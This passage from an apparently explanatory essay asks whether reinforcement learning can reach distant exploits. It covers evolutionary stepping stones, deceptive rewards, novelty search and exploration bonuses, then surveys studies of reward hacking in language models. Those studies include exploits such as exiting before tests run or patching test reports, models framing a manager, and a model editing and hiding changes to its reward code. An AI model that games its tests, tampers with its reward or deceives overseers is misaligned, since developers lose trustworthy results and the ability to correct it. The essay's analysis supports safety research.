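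Even punishing an intermediate function can help populations reach a better solution. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, started with Avida programs that could already perform both AND and EQU, using some of the same instructions for both. They rewarded EQU and penalized AND by taking away processing time. EQU performance improved most after programs lost the ability to perform AND. The penalty changed which mutations were harmful, so populations could cross what would otherwise have been a valley, a stretch of versions worse than those on either side. A penalty on one behavior could therefore make another easier to reach if the two interfere with each other.

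### Citrate use in bacteria

The best-known example in living organisms is Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. Each day, researchers transfer twelve populations to fresh liquid containing a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present, so most of the potential food goes uneaten. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use citrate. As of 2018, the other eleven had not, even after more than 60,000 generations.

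Blount, Borland and Lenski replayed evolution from samples taken at different points in the history of a population that had evolved to use citrate. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from early generations. Only samples from 20,000 generations or later produced any, apparently because earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

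The route takes only two mutations. One switches on a protein that brings citrate into the cell, which allows very weak use of it. The second lets the cell keep importing citrate efficiently. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that bacteria with just these two changes can use citrate fully, but that the route appears inaccessible without some earlier mutation.

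Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why. They put an equivalent of the first mutation into bacteria from many points in the population's history, then grew each altered strain together with an otherwise identical one. The mutation's effect on fitness changed over time:

- In the original ancestor, it raised fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest difference the method could detect.
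- In typical strains from about 10,000 to 20,000 generations, it lowered fitness by 5.4%.
- In strains from 25,000 to 27,000 generations, it made little or no difference.
- In strains from 29,000 generations onward, it raised fitness by 2.4%.

The first step was therefore probably rewarded from the start, but other mutations, which improved growth on glucose, were rewarded more. Bacteria carrying them would have displaced any early citrate users. Some of these improvements then made the citrate mutation harmful. It succeeded only after further changes restored its benefit and the remaining improvements on glucose became small.

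Other experiments support this explanation. When researchers starved *E. coli* for days or weeks with citrate available, the bacteria evolved full citrate use within about eight weeks. Under those conditions, even a slight ability to use citrate is a large advantage over not growing at all.

For premise 5, this means that whether a step is rewarded can change over time. In a single population, the same mutation was slightly helpful, then harmful, then helpful again, even though the environment stayed the same. A developer who measured the reward for a step toward an exploit at the start of training might get a different result later. A small reward may also make little difference while larger improvements are available, but matter much more once they run out. Something similar could happen when a language model stops improving at honest solutions, although we can't infer how often from the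 bacteria.

### From evolution to gradient training

Policy gradient training also strengthens variants that do well, but it treats unsuccessful ones differently. In Avida, a program can pass on a harmful mutation before selection removes its line, and the rest of the population is unaffected. A language model in training usually has a single set of weights. If an unusual move lowers a rollout's score, the next rollout doesn't inherit the move, and the update makes it less likely. To cross a valley, the policy would usually have to sample the costly move and the one that makes it worthwhile in the same rollout. This is more like the four Avida populations in which EQU required two mutations at once. Harmful stepping stones are therefore probably less useful in gradient training than in evolution.

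Hitchhiking has a closer equivalent in GRPO, where a useless or slightly harmful move shares the credit for a successful rollout. This undeserved credit tends to average out over many rollouts, so it has a lasting effect only if the policy combines the move with something useful before later updates undo the reinforcement.

Gradient training may also suffer less from the kind of competition that delayed citrate use. *E. coli* in this experiment reproduces asexually, so beneficial mutations in different cells can't combine, and one lineage usually displaces the other. A gradient update sums the gradients from every rollout in the batch, so a network can learn different things from different rollouts. Two learned behaviors still compete if the model can't do both in one attempt.

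Mutations don't occur more often when they would help. Policy gradient can learn from successful rollouts, which is a great advantage once there are any. Until then, a language model is in much the same position as the populations rewarded only for EQU. Its position is worse in one respect, because neutral mutations keep changing an Avida population even when no new function appears, while GRPO gets no learning signal when every rollout fails.

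The strength of selection differs as well. Even the simplest function in the 2003 experiment doubled a program's speed, and all nine together multiplied it by about 34 million. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, reduced these effects. No new functions evolved when the effects were about 7.5% or less, and only half of them evolved at about 20%. Sanford is a critic of mainstream evolutionary theory, and the thresholds apply only to the settings used in the study. Still, the result fits the toy model, in which a stepping stone has to be rewarded by a useful margin.

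Language model training can also miss small rewards. Suppose half of the 256 rollouts in a batch contain a step that raises the success rate from 50% to 51%. Random variation would typically shift the difference between the two halves' success rates by about 6 percentage points, so a single batch would provide almost no evidence that the step helps. Training could still strengthen the step over many batches, but much more slowly than one would expect from the Avida rewards.

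The most important difference is what the learner can do at the start. The Avida ancestor couldn't perform any logic function, whereas a pretrained language model can already write programs, search for files and follow multi-step instructions. The parents of the first programs to perform EQU might be a closer comparison, since they could already perform at least four simpler functions and were only one or two mutations away from EQU. Lenski and colleagues didn't test what happens when evolution starts from such a parent and only EQU earns reward.

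Rewards in Avida also preserve abilities. Lenski and colleagues expected EQU to evolve less often without rewards for simpler functions, because selection would no longer maintain those functions and random mutations would gradually break them. Ostrowski and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which programs with many functions lost most of their other functions when only EQU was rewarded. Gradient training doesn't damage unused abilities at random, although learning one task can interfere with another. A pretrained model may therefore keep an ability that current training doesn't reward and use it much later. The failure of all 50 EQU-only populations is strong evidence that a learner starting from almost nothing needs rewarded intermediates, but much weaker evidence that a language model does.

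## Deceptive rewards and stepping stones that do not pay

In the toy model of policy updates, an incomplete sequence earned no reward, so trying the first step did not lower the policy's score. In real tasks, the first step often does lower the score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap. To get out, a person has to push their fingers together, which seems to trap them further. A score based on how far apart the fingers are would fall with that push.

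A reward is *deceptive* when following it step by step leads the search away from the best solution. One cause is a valley of lower-scoring steps on the way to that solution. Harmful mutations sometimes helped Avida populations cross such valleys. Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" more loosely, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. That would include a plateau, where the reward gives no direction. A policy can drift on a plateau, but each update tends to push it back when it enters a valley.

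### A valley with two steps

Suppose a strategy has two steps. A rollout that skips the first step earns 0, one that takes the first but fails at the second loses c, and one that completes both earns 1. (The 0 stands for whatever the policy earns now, such as the average score of its honest attempts.) If p₁ is the probability of taking the first step and p₂ the probability of then completing the second, the average reward is

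J = p₁p₂ − p₁(1 − p₂)c = p₁[p₂(1 + c) − c].

The expression in brackets is the average reward of the rollouts that take the first step. Training strengthens that step only if the expression is positive, which requires p₂ to exceed c/(1 + c). For c = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. Below it, the average reward is negative, so training makes the first step rarer.

The second step has no such threshold. Once the policy has taken the first step, finishing always earns more reward than stopping halfway, so training strengthens the second step whenever the first is sampled. The gradient on the second step's logit is p₁ × p₂(1 − p₂)(1 + c), which is never negative but shrinks along with p₁. The policy therefore crosses the valley only if p₂ reaches 9% before the first step becomes too rare for the policy to practice the second.

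If both probabilities start at 1%, the push against the first step is initially about eight times as strong as the push toward the second. With exact gradients, the probability of the first step falls to about 1 in 45,000 rollouts before the probability of the second reaches 9% and the first begins to rise. The crossing takes about 1.4 million units of time, compared with about 5,000 if the first step carried no penalty.

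The cost and the second step's starting probability both make a very large difference. In each of these cases, the first step starts at 1%:

| Cost of the first step alone | Starting probability of the second step | Lowest probability of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1 in 130 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1 in 370 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 1 in 73 million |

With exact gradients, the policy crosses the valley in every case, because they never reduce a probability all the way to zero. Training on samples might fail, because at a probability of one in 45,000 the first step would turn up only about once in 180 batches of 256 rollouts, and updates for other behavior could easily undo what little the policy learned from it. Whether a reward is deceptive also depends on the policy. If practice on another task has already raised the probability of the second step above the threshold,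 the first step increases expected reward from the start and there is no valley.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the valley harder to cross. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 takes the first step and the other 15 earn 0. Its advantage is +3.9 if it completes the strategy and −3.9 if it fails, even though failing loses only 0.1. So while the first step is rare, it has to lead to success more than 50% of the time before GRPO strengthens it. Variants that skip this division keep the threshold at 9%.

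### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley proposed a search method that can't be deceived about the goal because it ignores the goal. Their *novelty search* keeps the usual cycle of an evolutionary algorithm, in which the highest-scoring members of a population produce mutated offspring, but changes the score:

1. Run each candidate and record a short description of what it did. For a robot in a maze, this is the place where it ended up.
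2. Compare this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest ones.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Let the most novel candidates reproduce.

The algorithm checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley tested it on a simulated robot that senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network steers the robot, and evolution changes the network. The ordinary version of the search scored each network by how close the robot finished to the goal. This is deceptive in a maze with dead ends near the goal, because a robot stuck in one outscores a robot partway along the true route. A third version selected networks at random. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

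| Basis for selection | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with outer walls opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress toward the goal worked no better than selecting at random. When novelty search solved the maze, it took about 35,000 evaluations on average, out of a limit of 250,000.

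The last column shows that rewarding novelty is useful when the environment limits the number of easy ways to be different. In the closed maze, a robot soon runs out of easy new places to end up and has to steer around walls to find more. With two outer walls removed, it can always reach somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

Novelty search's success also depends on how the designer describes behavior. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the closed hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in different corridors can be equally far from the goal, so the algorithm counted useful new positions as repeats. Adding detail did less harm, as performance didn't drop significantly when they recorded 200 positions along each robot's path.

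Novelty search also did better in a task harder than the mazes, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Its walkers covered 4.0 meters on average, against 2.9 meters for search that rewarded distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, and the best from search that rewarded distance covered 6.8. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

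A later experiment shows that the distance reward misled the search. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) placed invisible waypoints along the true route through the hard maze and rewarded robots for reaching them in order. Over 30 runs, this search needed about 27,000 evaluations on average, slightly fewer than novelty search's 33,000. With the original distance reward, only four of 30 runs succeeded. The waypoint rewards removed the deception, but the designers had to know the route to place them.

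Human judgment helped even more. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms picked promising robots from a screen and let novelty search produce variations on them. They solved the hard maze in about 7,500 evaluations, making around 32 choices per run. They could see the whole maze, but the waypoints also relied on knowledge of the route.

### Pictures that nobody was aiming for

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. It showed a user 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and the user chose the most appealing ones as parents of the next 15. Users could publish their pictures, and others could continue breeding from them. Over time, users found networks that drew recognizable butterflies, cars and skulls, although most such networks draw only blobs.

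In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used six of these pictures as targets. They kept Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the human choices with a score for how closely each picture matched the target. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and gave each of 20 runs up to 30,000 generations.

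| Target picture | Generations to the original on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users kept those pictures because they liked them, but selecting for resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the problem worse, because it would give these necessary ancestors even lower scores.

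The comparison is uneven because the researchers chose the targets after users had found them. Picbreeder users could succeed by finding any interesting picture, and they found thousands, whereas the automated runs had to reach a particular one. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that users who arrived with a specific picture in mind often found the site frustrating, and that evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to the final result can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there, but it doesn't show that undirected search reliably reaches a chosen target.

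Undirected search rarely returns to the same place, which is somewhat reassuring if a developer is worried about one particular exploit. But a developer worried about *any* severe exploit is closer to the position of the Picbreeder users, for whom many different discoveries counted.

### How far the lesson generalizes

Lehman and Stanley concluded in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The steps toward such an objective often don't resemble it, so a learner rewarded for closeness to the objective gets no reward for taking them. The problem gets worse as the objective becomes more ambitious.

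They tested part of this on 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs of each method per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than search guided by distance to the goal, so its earlier success didn't depend on one carefully designed maze. Novelty search avoids deception by ignoring the objective, but its success rate also fell as the shortest route grew longer, and no method reliably solved many mazes with routes of more than 80 squares.

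A more serious challenge comes from gradient descent. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rewrote the network behind the Picbreeder skull as a standard layered network that could compute exactly the same picture. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it directly to reproduce the skull. The resulting picture was virtually identical to the original. When they used the original, sparser arrangement of connections, all three training runs got stuck.

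Evolution had failed to reach the objective 20 times, but a different learning method with more connections could reach it. Whether a reward is deceptive therefore depends on the learner and what it can vary, as well as on the reward itself. A large language model has far more parameters than these networks, so it may face fewer dead ends. But Kumar and colleagues used supervised learning with the correct value for every pixel, which gives far more guidance than one score per rollout.

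Methods that combine reward with novelty often do better than methods that use either alone. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, built an artificial landscape where each region has three peaks. Combining solutions from the two lower peaks leads to the next, much better region, while the highest peak is a dead end. After 10,000 iterations, search by reward alone reached an average best score of 2.6, novelty search reached 6.5, and a method that kept the best solution in each neighborhood of behavior reached 22.4. When they stretched one dimension of the space a hundredfold, this method scored 9.6, barely above novelty search at 9.4, although a version that adjusted its own balance between reward and novelty reached 15.7. On a separate 30-dimensional problem, novelty search did slightly worse than reward alone.

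Similar archives now help language models improve software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing and running code) rewrite its own tools and instructions. Each new version that could still edit code went into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Better versions were more likely to become parents, but any version could be chosen. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. A variant that always built on its latest version did worse. The weights of the language model never changed, so this isn't reinforcement learning of the model. But the archive gives the overall system a way to reach better versions through worse ones, which GRPO lacks, because a bad intermediate version can stay in the archive until a later change makes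 it useful.

The claim about ambitious objectives thus holds best when a reward measures closeness to the final result and the route there first leads away from it. It isn't a general law, because adding waypoints or using a different learner was enough to overturn its standard examples. The claim makes premise 5 of the optimistic argument more plausible, because rewarding a final outcome often doesn't reward the steps toward it. It gives less support to premise 4, because novelty search crossed the maze with no reward for progress.

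### A valley in the training of a vision model

*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about images and videos. While reasoning in text, the model could also zoom in on part of an image or select a video frame. It was already good at reasoning in text but made mistakes with the new operations, so using them initially lowered its chance of a correct answer. Many questions also didn't require them.

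The researchers first taught the model the operations with 7,500 worked examples. At the start of reinforcement learning, it used them in about 55% of its rollouts. When only correct answers earned reward, that share fell to zero within 240 training steps.

Su and colleagues then added a *curiosity bonus*, which rewarded the model for using an operation only while it used operations on fewer than a set share of its attempts at a question. They also penalized excessive use. Usage still fell over the first 50 training steps, then stayed level for about 150 more. The model began to benefit from the operations only after about 200 steps, and its usage then climbed to about 80%. Across four benchmarks, the model trained with the bonus scored 2.5 points higher on average than the one trained without it.

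The two-step model shows the same pattern. If the first step earns a bonus b, training strengthens it once p₂ exceeds (c − b)/(1 + c). A bonus as large as c removes the valley, so training can keep improving the second step until the first is worth taking without the bonus. If the bonus is larger than c and never ends, the first step is rewarding on its own, which weakens the incentive to finish.

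One version of the model learned an exploit of this sort. It had learned the operations from examples that never showed how to recover from an error. During reinforcement learning, it called the operations more and more often, ignored the error messages, and worked out the answer from text, so it collected both the curiosity bonus and the reward for a correct answer. *Pixelis* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a curiosity reward alone made a model use visual tools more often but switch between them erratically. Adding a light penalty and a reward for coherent sequences of operations gave better results.

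### Keeping language models exploring

Ordinary training tends to make a language model explore less. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes how continued reinforcement learning pushes a model toward a single standard way of solving each problem. Researchers often track this with *entropy*, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many options and low when it nearly always picks the same one. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), standard GRPO quickly reduced entropy and the variety of answers on two sets of mathematics problems. Entropy stayed significantly higher with an extra term that encouraged the model to move away from its previous policy while staying near a reference model.

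The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, but the right strength is hard to find. In the two-step model, suppose the second step almost never succeeds, and an entropy bonus of strength α applies to the first decision. The first step stops becoming rarer when α × ln((1 − p₁)/p₁) equals c. With c = 0.1 and α = 0.02, it settles at about one rollout in 150. Halving α to 0.01 lowers this to one in 22,000. A strength that keeps one step in use may therefore be useless for another that loses twice as much reward.

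Published results also suggest that the strength of an entropy bonus matters. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, reports that a fixed entropy bonus isn't enough to prevent the collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyzes training that rewards a model when its answer agrees with its other answers. In one simplified case with ten possible answers, an entropy bonus works as intended only at strengths between 0.363 and 0.546. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, changes how fast the model collapses onto one answer but not where it ends up.

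Other methods reward more specific kinds of variety. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for rarely seen final answers, for unfamiliar rollouts, and for answers that differ in meaning from the rest. It also lists methods that give extra weight to correct but improbable rollouts. According to the survey, bonuses for rare final answers reduced the collapse and improved accuracy. *LaDi-RL* (2026) varies a model's continuous internal representation instead of its choice of tokens, and reports higher pass@1 and pass@k.

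More exploration doesn't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model that searches for passages to answer questions. One version received a 0.1 bonus whenever it retrieved a set of passages that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved. This version could solve four problems of the hardest kind in the test that the untrained model could not, but it could no longer solve three others. Training on correct answers alone gave a larger net gain. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so there was little variety left to add.

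Most of these studies measure whether a model keeps behaviors it already has. Keeping them could help it cross a valley, where it has to keep taking a first step that lowers its reward until it gets better at the second, but only the Pixel Reasoner experiment shows this happening. None of the studies shows that a bonus can lead a language model to a strategy like the five-move exploit, which would take billions of rollouts to occur in full even once. A bonus for unusual text might work about as badly there as novelty search did in the opened maze, because a language model can easily write something new in almost endless ways.

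### Exploits across the same valleys

A deceptive reward can steer training away from an extreme exploit, just as it can from an intended solution. Suppose a coding model solves half its problems honestly. Looking for the scoring program uses up some of its length limit, so its success rate drops to 40% when the search fails. When the search produces a working exploit, the rollout always passes. Searching therefore raises the expected success rate only if it produces a working exploit more than a sixth of the time. A model that has never completed such an exploit is below that threshold, so training will discourage it from looking.

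This protection is weakest on hard problems. If the model solves 5% of them without searching, and a failed search lowers that to 4%, searching raises the overall solve rate once it succeeds more than about 1% of the time. If the model solves 90% without searching, and a failed search lowers that to 72%, searching has to succeed more than about 64% of the time to raise the solve rate. Searching can therefore earn positive credit on some problems and negative credit on others in the same training run.

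Developers also have good reasons to remove valleys. A model that abandons a useful tool because its first attempts are clumsy is a commercial problem, and the usual remedies don't distinguish between useful and harmful first steps. An entropy bonus keeps the model trying both kinds. An archive like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine could preserve a half-finished exploit as well as a half-finished improvement. Novelty search has already helped find unintended behavior. Lehman and Stanley mention that other researchers have used it to find hidden bugs in models of software.

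Rewarding rare *correct* solutions could also remove the protection that saturation provides. When one hack and 15 honest solutions all pass, they get equal rewards, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the hack. But suppose rollouts that used the same strategy had to share a reward of 1. If the honest rollouts all used one strategy, each would receive one fifteenth, while the hack would keep the whole reward. The hack's advantage would then be 3.9, the same as if it had been the only rollout to pass.

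## Stepping stones from pretraining, other tasks and planning

The five-move exploit occurs once in ten billion rollouts because the policy makes each move only 1% of the time. But a language model's training outside this task could also raise those probabilities. If it had already raised each one to 50%, the full exploit would occur in one rollout in 32, or about eight times in a batch of 256.

This could happen without any reward for partial progress in the task itself. The model might have read about the exploit before reinforcement learning began or earned reward for a milder exploit in another task, or it might work out a plan during a single attempt. These possibilities cast doubt on premise 4 of the optimistic argument, that training reaches a distant strategy only through a chain of rewarded stepping stones. They also cast doubt on premise 3, that each update shifts probability only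 toward behavior close to what the policy has just sampled.

### Exploits in the training text

The best-known experiment on training a model with text about exploits is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They trained a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then ran reinforcement learning in some of the company's own coding environments, where the cheats worked. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

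Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They generated about 70,000 documents, styled as news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described three exploits: ending the program before any test has run, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, and changing the test report to "passed". They trained the models on these documents, then on some general instruction following, and finally with reinforcement learning on competition programming problems. The reinforcement learning prompts did not mention the exploits.

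The documents clearly taught the models about the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25–30% of their answers, compared with 0–7% before. But on coding problems without hints, the document-trained models very rarely hacked, and the original models never did.

At that rate, both Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) reliably learned to hack during reinforcement learning, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. All four learned to hack when the prompt also described the exploits. So the documents raised the frequency of the exploits from apparently zero to a low rate, and reinforcement learning then increased it in the Olmo models without rewarding partial versions of any exploit.

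Golechha and colleagues had to make other changes before this worked. They chose problems that a much stronger model solved only about 5% of the time, so there were few honest successes to compete with a hack. They also sampled more rollouts per problem and loosened the cap on how much an update can raise an action's probability. A developer wouldn't necessarily use all of these settings, though hard problems and large groups of rollouts are useful for honest training too.

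Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that the expected answers were wrong and only an exploit could pass. The system prompt contained hints about the exploits. After training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers, the model learned the exploits faster and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 training steps. Runs that learned to hack ended up hacking about 100% of the time, with or without the documents. The documents both explained the exploits and presented them favorably, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

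A much smaller amount can be enough when the model sees examples instead of descriptions. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models two files, one with a Countdown problem and one with the program that checks the answer. A model could earn reward by solving the problem or by editing either file. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning alone.

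They then took the models that had not learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these (roughly 190) had passed by cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, most of the larger models learned to cheat, and two ended with cheating rates above 96%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

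Khalifa and colleagues also removed the cheating solutions and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models that had ended above 96%. Its hacking rate stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Removing the solutions is similar to removing the rewards for simpler functions in Avida, and the result is good evidence that the model needed the examples to learn the exploit within that budget. But the examples were complete exploits that it had copied from another model, rather than steps that it had tried and been rewarded for.

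The examples also determined which exploit the model learned. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always replaced the checking program. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without examples instead changed the target number to match a sum it could compute. So text about one exploit doesn't necessarily make a different one more likely.

### What the need for documents implies

An optimist can reasonably point out that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to discover reward hacks without synthetic documents or hints in the prompt (Yudelson and Ivanov, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*). If so, a capable model can go through a lot of training without trying available exploits that are only a few lines long. The six models that resisted cheating in Countdown-Code fit this pattern.

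In Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiment, by contrast, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b found their first exploits fairly easily, without documents or descriptions of the exploits. Both models trained on a varied set of coding environments with exploitable scoring. GPT-OSS-120b is one of the two models that had failed to learn hacking in the replication of Anthropic's experiment, even after reading 70,000 documents on the subject.

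The environments probably explain the difference. The replication offered three exploits, while Yudelson and Ivanov's environments allowed many, so a model was more likely to stumble on one. Yudelson and Ivanov also used a curriculum to encourage exploration. Even so, Kimi never found an exploit in one of their environments, a set of software repair tasks. Finding exploits unaided is therefore hard in some settings, but a developer can't infer that from a model's behavior in other settings.

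The need for documents also provides less protection than it might seem, because ordinary pretraining data includes descriptions of reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues think such documents could easily get into a model's training data, or may already have. However, their models were trained on nothing else during that stage, a far higher concentration than internet data would contain. Concentration mattered in Countdown-Code. With 2,000 examples in total, models trained on 5% cheating solutions started to hack later than those trained on 10% or 20%, and two of the three models tested also ended with lower rates of hacking.

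All of these exploits are short. A model can learn from a document that ending a program early may pass its tests, and then do so in one line. Taking over a scoring program on a separate machine would require details about that system that no published document is likely to contain. A model could still get the general idea from reading, which could make the first steps more likely, but none of these experiments tests whether that would be enough.

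### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

The spread to unrelated misbehavior bears on premise 3 because it shows how widely a single set of updates can change a model's behavior. In one of Golechha and colleagues' tests, the model works as a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the company will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. After reinforcement learning on programming problems, the smaller Olmo model framed the manager in 65% of attempts in one run and 39% in the other. The larger one did so in 25% and 15%. What the models write to frame the manager has almost nothing in common with a program that exits before its tests.

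The results vary a lot between experiments:

| Experiment | How the models were introduced to the exploits | Models that learned to hack | Spread to other misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents | Two of four | Uneven, mostly in the test with the manager |
| Golechha and colleagues | Descriptions in the prompt, with an instruction not to use them | All four, in most settings | Some, mostly in two tests |
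| Jose and Stastny | Hints in the prompt, with or without documents | The one model tested, in most runs | Rose as hacking began, and more with documents |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | None, but varied environments and a curriculum | Both | Almost none |

Some of the misbehavior in the replication may have causes other than learning to hack. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly toward misbehavior when it had the same training with the exploits disabled, and training on the documents alone made two of the four models behave worse. Jose and Stastny's evidence is cleaner, since misbehavior rose together with hacking in the runs that learned to hack, and runs that never did showed no comparable increase. In document-trained models, misbehavior then leveled off once every rollout was earning full reward and the updates had shrunk to almost nothing.

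Jose and Stastny also found that a line in the prompt saying that hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case could prevent the spread. The model still learned to hack, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. The rewarded behavior was nearly the same with or without the line, but it generalized differently depending on what the prompt implied about it. This kind of closeness is conceptual, as in Turner's example of an animal that learns from a wolf to run from a bear. These results contradict premise 3 if it means that updates only affect similar text or similar actions. They are consistent with it if it means that updates affect whatever the network represents as similar, but then nobody can tell in advance which behaviors are close.

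These experiments showed the spread of a willingness to do things that the models could already do, such as framing a colleague by email. Acquiring the skill for a long exploit is different. But if a capable model avoids an exploit only because it is unwilling, this spread would make the exploit much more likely.

### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) is the classic test of whether reward for mild exploits makes a severe one more likely in a different task. Anthropic trained a model on a sequence of environments in which cheating paid, and each environment required a worse kind of cheating than the one before. The last was for testing only, so the model never earned reward there. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, later reproduced the sequence with small changes. It runs roughly as follows:

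1. The model agrees with the user's political views.
2. It praises work that it knows to be poor.
3. It reports that a checklist is complete when it isn't.
4. It edits a checklist file so that unfinished research tasks look finished.
5. It can edit the code that computes its own reward.

Some of what the model learned at each stage carried over to the next before it had trained there. In the final environment, it rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Its true rate was therefore probably below 3 in 100,000, so the sequence of stages made tampering at least 45 times more common.

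Although the model tampered very rarely, one in 730 is a fairly high rate for reinforcement learning to start from. It is about 0.14%, which is higher than the 0.09% from which Qwen3-4B climbed to 79%. If tampering had earned reward in the final environment, training with batches of 256 rollouts would have produced a rewarded example about once every three batches. Anthropic didn't run this training, so we don't know how quickly the model would have learned.

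Anthropic also tried to undo the effect. Adding harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model to stop being sycophantic reduced tampering substantially, which suggests that sycophancy and tampering had something in common. But the model still tampered significantly more often than the comparison model.

The setup made tampering easier than normal. Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty in every training environment, told the model that it was in training, gave it a hidden space to plan in, and let it access the code. The result was also hard to reproduce with another model. When McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the sequence by the ordinary method, it never tampered with its reward. In two of their three runs, it produced so few successful exploits in the third environment that they had to stop training.

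Anthropic supplied four rewarded stepping stones, so the experiment doesn't show a model reaching a severe exploit without them. It is still a problem for the optimist, because the stepping stones were complete exploits in other tasks, and a developer who examined only the final environment would have missed them. The same is true of the small graphs that prepared a model for larger ones.

### How far milder exploits carry over

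Later studies also found that learning one exploit often makes others more common. In Countdown-Code, models learned to edit the checking program and were then tested on HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, with some of the test cases visible. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible cases, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The models usually cheated by copying the expected answers into their code, which was not the method they had learned. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after training on the o4-mini solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came from the reward.

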